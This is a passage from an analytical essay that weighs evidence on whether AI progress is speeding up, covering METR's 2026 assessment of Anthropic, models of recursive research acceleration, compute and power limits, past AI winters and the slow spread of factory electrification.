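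Some of that gap exists because METR timed newcomers, and an expert who already knows a project can finish a task much faster, perhaps up to ten times as fast. The rest probably reflects how untidy real work is. People may also hand over harder tasks as their tools improve, which would hold down the success rate even as the models got better. Still, Naam's objection is a serious problem for using the benchmark trend to predict when AI can do research unsupervised. It is less damaging to the claim that capabilities sped up in 2024, because OpenAI's figures begin in 2026.

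### Checkable tasks and judgment

The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best. METR's tasks are tidy even for software work. Second Thoughts notes that the tasks in METR's two main sets averaged 3.2 on METR's own 16-point "messiness" scale, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

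METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found some evidence of similar growth. The trends were broadly exponential, but time horizons differed widely between domains, and the data for many of these tests were weaker.

METR's November update also tested judgment. Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and called the more creative tests a welcome change. These results show that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. They don't show how quickly judgment is improving, or whether that improvement has sped up, because nobody has comparable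 scores from 2023 or 2024.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Changes in when companies release models can look like changes in how fast the models improve. If a company's best internal model gains a steady 12 points a year and the company releases one model a year, the public version is on average 6 points behind. Switching to a release every three months shrinks the average gap to 1.5 points, so the public version gains an extra 4.5 points during the switch even though research has not sped up.

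This effect is temporary, so it can't explain a pace that stays higher for two years. Epoch AI also checked for it by preparing its data in four ways, one of which filled in the scores between releases with straight lines so that frequent releases would not count for more. Its main conclusions held in all four.

Leaving out unreleased models can hide a speed-up instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raises the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, the figure in METR's assessment of the company. Mowshowitz thinks this rules out a one-time jump.

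A fair comparison dates every model the same way. If older models are dated from their public release and the newest from the day they first ran inside the company, the last part of the line will look too steep. The baseline matters too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that progress between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the flat year after GPT-4, may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent speed-up would be a return to a more normal pace.

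## What has driven the recent speed-up?

The speed-up that began in 2024 and any further speed-up since late 2025 may have had different causes. The four main candidates are faster growth in training compute, a large one-time gain from the switch to RL and long reasoning, better algorithms and training data, and AI systems that have begun to speed up AI research. The last matters most for the future because it could keep raising the pace.

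These explanations overlap. An AI system that helps with research improves the next model mainly through better algorithms and data. If AI were speeding up research, algorithms would improve faster, but the same would happen if a company hired more researchers.

### More compute, or a new use for it

Faster growth in compute is the easiest explanation to test. Under the log-linear law, doubling the pace of progress would have required compute to grow 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI's estimates for frontier language models show no acceleration close to that. Steady growth in compute probably explains much of the progress since 2020, but not the speed-up.

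The switch to RL fits 2024 and 2025 much better. Raising RL's share of training compute gives a boost that ends when the share stops rising. Epoch AI found that the trend steepened with reasoning models, as one would expect from such a switch. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Since such a boost is temporary, the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of spending on compute.

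If the one-off gain from expanding RL were the only cause of the speed-up, progress should have started to slow by now. By xAI's account, its RL had already reached the scale of pretraining in July 2025, yet scores on Anthropic's benchmark index rose faster after October 2025 than before. A company that expanded RL later would also get the gain later, and outsiders don't know when Anthropic did so. RL could therefore still explain part of the recent speed-up, but only if Anthropic expanded it well after xAI did.

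### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the period since October 2025 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

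Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. The team also saw historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, and held about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's test results.

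METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace (interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The estimate depends partly on three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October 2026. The team could date each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts them on much the same timeline as models that were eventually released, and reduces the risk that inconsistent dates made the end of the trend look too steep.

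The interval leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR also got a much lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading. If the first explanation is right, much of the apparent doubling is Anthropic's recovery from a low starting point.

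Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment is partly based on evidence METR couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

Anthropic had given lower figures in public. Its August risk report described the effect of AI on its research as a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version of the report put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the unpublished version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration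 that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

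Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, according to Mowshowitz. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times is consistent with that figure but supersedes it because it includes newer models. Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

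### What must have sped up if compute did not

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the speed-up. If METR is right, another driver of progress must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because compute normally accounts for a large part of progress.

Take the earlier example, in which effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. Progress at x times the old pace then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 15^x a year. When training compute still grows only fivefold, better algorithms have to supply the rest:

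| Overall pace compared with before | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly gain needed from algorithms | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 44-fold | 9-fold | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 172-fold | 34-fold | 3.2 |
| 3.0 | 3,375-fold | 675-fold | 5.9 |

The last column compares rates on a logarithmic scale. If the overall pace increased by a factor of 1.9, algorithms would have to improve more than three times as fast as before. The figures are averages for the whole field, not Anthropic's own numbers, and the calculation counts better training data as an algorithmic gain. Still, the calculation shows how strong METR's claim is.

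The speed-up may instead reflect the kind of tasks the AECI measures, which are easy to check and therefore the kind on which RL works best. A company that trained on more tasks resembling the benchmarks could raise its score quickly without a matching rise in overall training efficiency. Infobae reports that METR lists this focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

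### How much of it is AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the current pace were only 1.3 times the old one, AI would account for 0.24 of the 0.3 increase.

The 80% is a subjective judgment rather than a reproducible calculation. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. An Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

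The interviews offer a plausible account of how AI helps. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI assistance. Here AI is mostly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs that it might soon.

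Anthropic's employees report far larger gains for themselves than the index shows for the company. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

Even if the twelvefold figure for individuals were accurate, the company wouldn't be 12 times as fast. Suppose that half the time needed to produce a better model goes to work that staff can speed up, and half to waiting for training runs and experiments. If the first half becomes 12 times as fast, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% as long, which makes it 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the process would only be twice as fast.

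METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but considered the evidence for it inadequate.

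Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. His argument relies on a line of code being as useful and concise as it was before 2025. AI-written code could easily be longer than necessary, which would inflate the count. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

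An experiment would be better evidence than surveys or line counts, but experiments have become difficult to run. With data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with a second trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost some of the people who gained most and understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on each task. The early 2025 result is very weak evidence about late 2026, and no trial of similar quality has replaced it.

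### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how they rate each other's work could affect the result.

Claude leads 26% of the work, but this does not necessarily speed up research much. If that 26% took no time and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the same work would finish at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude might also lead projects that no one would otherwise have had time for, and their benefit depends on how valuable they are.

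According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches 92%. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate, in which case both projections would be too high.

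On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published an account of AI's role in its research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. Ramez Naam interpreted the September evidence on real research tasks as showing no improvement. If correct, this would have been a good reason to doubt that agents were becoming much more useful to researchers.

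OpenAI's November update supersedes that interpretation because the estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Naam's objection about reliability still applies.

Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At March's success rate of 23%, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, which saves about 6%. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, which saves 29%. Most of the early improvement in agents only offsets the time spent supervising them, so a steady rise in success can lead to a sudden rise in productivity.

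OpenAI cautions that its researchers changed what they delegated during this period. Harder tasks would hide some of the agents' improvement. But if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those, part of the rise reflects better delegation, which still saves time, rather than better agents.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on the removed material, but not what the material was.

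The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can examine the estimate of 1.9 but have to take the 80% largely on trust. They can't check whether Anthropic's algorithms really improved several times as fast as before, or whether the gains came mostly from pretraining or from RL. They also can't compare growth in staff with growth in results to see whether hiring might explain more than METR thinks.

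METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Full publication would therefore have let other researchers try other interpretations, though it would not have settled the question.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said the details were commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, since METR is worried about a faster race. But it also gives any company a reason to keep its most important evidence private, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including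 where it stood against its safety policy.

METR disclosed some limits on its independence, according to Bot Mutiny. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about this split.

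### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

A single boost to research speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI software gets twice as good each time the total research effort to date doubles, and the effort put in each year is double that of the year before. Software then doubles in quality once a year. If AI assistance doubles everyone's output overnight, with no further boost, software doubles 1.58 times in the first year, 1.22 times in the second and 1.10 times in the third. The pace falls back towards one doubling a year as the total effort to date catches up with the higher yearly effort.

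To keep the pace high, AI's contribution has to keep growing. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), set out when this could happen without any increase in hardware. By software they mean everything that makes AI more capable on the same chips, including training methods and data. Their condition depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort:

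software = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research per month, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much work. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the last. Whether software progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1, slows down if r is less than 1, and has a constant doubling time if r is exactly 1.

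Two made-up cases show the difference. In both, the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months:

| Doubling of cumulative effort | Months taken if r = 2 | Software level if r = 2 | Months taken if r = 0.5 | Software level if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Second | 6 | 16 | 17 | 2.0 |
| Third | 3 | 64 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 256 | 34 | 4.0 |

With r = 2, each doubling of effort makes software four times as good. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but AI does that work four times as fast, so the doubling takes half as long. Software becomes 256 times as good in under two years. With r = 0.5, each doubling of effort makes software 1.4 times as good, so the next one takes 1.4 times as long, and a fourfold improvement takes more than seven years. AI does all the research in both cases, so fully automating research is not enough to make progress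 accelerate.

The main objection to this model is that research also needs experiments, and experiments need compute. A thousand AI researchers with enough chips for ten experiments would spend most of their time waiting. One way to include this is to suppose that

research effort = (AI labour)^a × (compute for experiments)^(1 − a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. If compute stays fixed, software progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. With r = 2 and a = 0.4, the product is 0.8. AI labour still quadruples each time cumulative effort doubles, but research speeds up by only 4^0.4, or 1.74 times, while the next doubling takes twice as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 15% longer than the one before. With a = 0.6, research speeds up 2.3 times and each doubling takes 13% less time. A moderate disagreement about how much experiments matter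 is enough to turn an accelerating process into one that slows down.

Compute doesn't stay fixed in practice, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But small experiments can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL settings started badly but ended up ahead. If the most valuable experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve, small ones are a poor substitute.

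METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which counts somewhat against the objection in the short run. However, METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

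A single year of faster progress can't show whether the speed-up will compound. Anthropic's pace could have doubled even with r well below 1, because the company was also adding compute and staff, and because AI assistance was growing from almost nothing. Estimating r would require comparing research effort with the resulting improvement in software over several years, and Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

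## Has AI progress paused before, and could it pause again?

Histories of AI usually describe two "winters", one from about 1974 to 1980 and a longer one that began around 1987. In both, sponsors cut funding after the field failed to deliver what its leaders had promised. A much shorter stall followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Funding, public attention and capability didn't all stop together in these episodes, so the episodes support different conclusions about whether another pause is likely and how much time it would give society to adapt.

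### The disputed winter of the 1970s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organization. Programs then solved problems mainly by searching through possible sequences of actions. With 10 options at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step sequences and 10 billion times as many twenty-step sequences, so methods that worked on toy problems ran out of time and memory on real ones. Researchers coped by keeping the problems tiny. SHRDLU, a program from 1971, could hold an impressive conversation about blocks on a simulated table. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, SHRDLU's creator later called the dialogue carefully scripted and said the program never worked reliably even in that small world.

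Governments became less willing to fund AI research. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI at most universities. In the United States, Congress had by then barred ARPA (later DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use. Researchers had few other sources of funding because, according to the National Academies, most federal money for AI came from ARPA and other parts of the department.

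In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh argues that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing. The AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year, compared with about 19% a year over the previous four years.

Membership figures only show how many people were interested in AI, but its capabilities also kept improving. Researchers at Stanford built Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections. Carnegie Mellon's speech research disappointed DARPA, which had hoped for a system that pilots could command by voice, but commercial speech recognition later used methods from the same group.

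### The collapse of expert systems

Mycin was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. The computer maker DEC used an expert system that began with 480 rules to configure customers' orders. DEC said that this system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year. The Japanese government set aside $850 million to develop computers that could converse, translate and reason, and the US government spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, which promised self-driving military vehicles.

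Expert systems were expensive to maintain. They couldn't learn and they failed on unusual cases, so people had to revise the rules by hand. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, which few other companies could afford. The market for the specialized computers that ran such software, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 as ordinary workstations caught up. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of that year. After about 1990, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the programme's AI aims disappeared into a government effort to build supercomputers and networks.

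Haigh describes the result as a two-decade slump. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010.

Capability kept improving during those years, often under other names, even though money and attention fell. Speech recognition advanced within Strategic Computing while the vehicle failed, and the self-driving research the programme had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh traces the field's move towards probabilistic methods and the revival of neural networks, which researchers mostly called machine learning. The compute used to train models also kept doubling about every two years. But the dominant method had stalled, and a replacement took roughly two decades to become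 as prominent.

Customers stopped buying AI products in the late 1980s because the products weren't worth their upkeep. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator compares the 1980s boom with the current one in language models and points out that a commercial bust also reduces research funding and changes what researchers study. AI revenue was growing quickly in early 2026, so the conditions that set off the 1987 collapse were absent. They could return if large customers decide that AI costs more than it saves.

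### The flat year after GPT-4

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 126.9 in February 2024, a rate of 1.2 points a year. After April 2024 it rose by about 15 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, a model that scores 1.1 points higher can complete software tasks about 16% longer, and one that scores 15 points higher can complete tasks eight times as long.

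Even the small rise may be noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, a range more than twice as large as that year's gain.

But research can continue while the index is flat. The ECI covers only released models, and its frontier is the score of the best one. If one company releases a model 15 points ahead of its rivals and the rivals then gain 14 points, the frontier doesn't move, even though most of the industry has improved a lot. Companies also have models that outsiders never use. The Indian Express reports that METR's data on Anthropic included an unreleased model from 2022. If companies held back their best models in future, the index would be about as flat as it was in 2023.

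Users did experience a pause, because for about a year the public had nothing clearly better than GPT-4. This gave schools, employers and regulators a fixed level of ability to get used to, though they could not have known how long the pause would last.

### Does a new method always arrive in time?

Optimists expect such pauses to be short. They argue that progress from each method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, but that overall progress continues because researchers find another method before the last one levels off. The best recent example is the switch to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new way of training rather than to much more training compute. Since o1 was released in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a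 year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

That 6 is the closest thing to an estimate of how fast progress would have been without RL, but it could be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that xAI may have trained the ordinary version of Grok 3 on text written by reasoning models. If other developers did the same, some of the 6 points also came from RL, which would push the estimate too high. It could be too low because developers probably put less effort into ordinary models once reasoning models did better, whereas without RL they would have put more effort into pretraining.

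Whether anyone notices a handover depends on its timing. Suppose that each method adds 20 points over five years, in yearly steps of 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2:

| Year | First method alone | Total if the second starts in year 4 | Total if the second starts in year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
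| 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Progress runs smoothly through the handover if the start is early, but nearly stops for three years if it is late. The two histories are identical through year 3, so we can't tell from a smooth record so far which will follow.

The historical record is short and mixed. RL arrived in time to avoid a pause, but the move from expert systems to neural networks left a long gap, even though researchers had already revived neural networks in the 1980s. If longer reasoning at inference counts as a separate method, there are two recent successes instead of one. This is still weak evidence, because if each new method had only an even chance of arriving in time, two in a row would happen a quarter of the time.

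RL also worked at a very small scale, an advantage that its successor may lack. By an estimate that Epoch AI cites, the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 cost only about $1 million, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. Companies could multiply RL spending by ten and still spend less on it than on pretraining. To use a new method that works only at full scale, companies would have to take chips away from their existing training.

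Another good year would not by itself show that a new curve had begun. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, a participant asked whether a new curve would be the likely explanation if progress continued in a straight line through the end of the year. Ord replied that existing methods still had room to scale. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had already used ten times as much pretraining compute as earlier models.

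### What could run short

The fast growth of RL from its small base is the source of AI progress most certain to end. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explained why. OpenAI's o3 used ten times the RL compute of o1, released four months earlier. At that pace, RL compute grows a thousandfold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL took 6 × 10²³ operations and the largest training runs more than 10²⁶, or roughly 170 times as many. RL starting from R1's level would close that gap in about 11 months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total compute, so its growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, would fall by 80%.

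Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for R1 cost about 20% as much as pretraining. DeepSeek later disclosed a much lower share, 5.5% of GPU-hours, but at tenfold growth every four months, an error of that size moves the date by only about two months. The larger uncertainty is how much leading companies have spent since. In July 2025, xAI said it had reached parity with pretraining, while Ord thought seven months later that a hundredfold increase was still possible. At the pace from o1 to o3, even a hundredfold increase would have been completed by October 2026.

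Chip supply limits total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for the leading language models is growing fivefold. If both trends continue, the largest training run's share of the world's new computing power will double each year. If that share were 3% this year, it would reach 100% in about five years. Growth in training compute must slow towards 2.5-fold before then, unless chip factories expand faster. Memory chips could hold back RL in particular, because extra processors without enough fast memory would do little to speed up rollouts.

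This limit did not seem to be slowing the largest runs by spring 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, guesses from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the model took about 10²⁷ operations to train, roughly in line with the long-run trend. It adds that if Anthropic was above the trend, the jump in ability may be temporary.

Power supply takes longer to build than software. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, had 0.3 gigawatts operating in Abilene, Texas, with six more US sites under construction and over 9 gigawatts projected by 2029. Reaching 9 gigawatts by the end of 2029 would require capacity to grow about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's whole power supply grew at that rate, increasing training compute fivefold a year would still require chips to do twice as much calculation per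 watt each year, or training to use a rising share of the electricity. Stargate is starting from a single site, so OpenAI's total power supply, which includes power at other companies' data centres, will probably grow more slowly than Stargate's.

Funding has so far kept up with the growth in compute. If chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, growing compute fivefold a year requires spending to grow 3.3-fold a year. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and faster in early 2026. He considers it crucial whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year once it makes up most of that revenue. Spending growth has to slow eventually, because spending of $100 billion a year that grew 3.3-fold annually would reach $3.7 trillion after three years, nearly four times OpenAI's 2018 estimate of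 world spending on computer hardware.

Companies will keep paying only if better models are worth the extra cost. The participant who opened the discussion with Ord considered one test of this. If a task twice as long saves twice as much in wages, doubling task length can justify at most doubling costs. With task lengths doubling every four months and training compute growing fivefold a year, compute grows only 1.7-fold each time task length doubles, so training passes the test. The participant thought the test too simple, and it leaves out the cost of running the models. Competition could also force developers to pass most of the savings on to customers, leaving too little revenue to pay for the next run.

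RL also uses up its training tasks, because a model learns nothing from a question when every attempt succeeds. Once a model gets a question right 99% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group of 16 will succeed about 85% of the time. In May 2025, Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied new problems, and that experiments to learn which tasks and scoring methods work could cost far more than the final training run. DeepSeek's gains from larger and more varied task sets in September 2026 suggest that at least one developer had not yet run out of useful tasks. Tasks with slow or ambiguous results remain much harder to supply.

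### What slower growth in compute would do

By the yearly-gain formula, progress due to compute is proportional to the logarithm of compute's annual growth factor. If growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, that logarithm would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, and this part of the yearly gain would fall by 57%. How much total progress slowed would depend on algorithms. With the 15.5 points per tenfold increase from OpenAI's o3 chart as a scale, the effects are:

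| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Points a year, compute growing fivefold | Points a year, compute growing twofold | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 3-fold | 18.2 | 12.1 | 34% |
| 34-fold | 34.6 | 28.4 | 18% |

The loss is 6.2 points in every row, so it matters less as algorithms contribute more. The last row assumes that algorithms improve fast enough to make the overall pace 1.9 times the old one without faster growth in compute, as METR's estimate for Anthropic implies. Even after the slowdown in compute, progress in that row would be about 1.6 times the old pace of 18.2 points.

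The main reason to expect a larger slowdown than the table shows is that researchers need chips to test better algorithms, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. If it reduced the annual improvement in algorithms from threefold to twofold, the total gain would fall from 18.2 points to 9.3, or by about half.

If companies stopped increasing their spending but held it at the level they had reached, the effect would be milder than many people expect. Chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 62% of the pace Genewein and colleagues get by multiplying all three trends.

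A stall like the one after GPT-4 would require much more. During that stall, the best ECI score rose at about 8% of its later pace. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a repeat would mean that effective compute grew by only about 24% a year, whereas the middle row of the table assumes fifteenfold yearly growth. No single limit on chips, power or money would slow growth that much unless spending collapsed and reduced research staff too. A ceiling on what present methods can learn could cause such a stall, since the log-linear formula assumes there is no ceiling.

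### Two forecasts for 2027

In the February discussion, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 because RL still had room to grow, new chips were about to arrive, and companies could raise benchmark scores by spending more on inference. He suggested that after that, scaling might matter about half as much as before. He also thought benchmarks understated the problem, since RL helps mainly with tasks that companies can score and care enough about to train on. *METR Time Horizons* had made a similar forecast based on the growth of RL's share of compute.

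In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic faced no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months. This is evidence against a pause in the near term, though METR had little confidence in the finding. In conclusions that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration but warned that it might have missed important bottlenecks.

Both forecasts cover most of 2027, but they could both turn out right. Ord's argument is mainly about what companies gain from more compute. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance with research, which could improve algorithms fast enough to hide falling returns from compute. The slight slowdown that Ord expected for 2026 did not appear in Anthropic's scores. This is modest evidence in METR's favour, though Ord's main prediction is about the period after those scores end. The period METR considers is also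 short, so a shortage of power or chips that takes effect in 2028 would not contradict anything it found.

I think some slowdown before 2030 is likely, because training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. The slowdown would probably be gradual, and progress would continue from whatever models can do by then. If the yearly gain halved at the end of 2027, the next two years together would bring roughly as much progress as one year did before.

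## Did earlier technologies give society time to adapt?

Society can have time to adapt to a technology that keeps improving if people are slow to adopt it. Electric power in American factories is the best-known example. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and the first factory probably ran machinery on it a year later. But electric motors did not supply half the power that drove factory machines until about 1919, and the largest gains in output came in the following decade.

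In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian David (1990) used this history to explain why productivity was growing more slowly than before computers arrived, even though they had spread through American offices in the 1980s. He pointed out that people in 1900 were about as far in time from Edison's first power stations as people in 1990 were from the first microprocessors. In 1900, electric motors drove only about 5% of factory machinery.

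### From one central motor to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this determined the layout of the whole building, because machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day however few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room.

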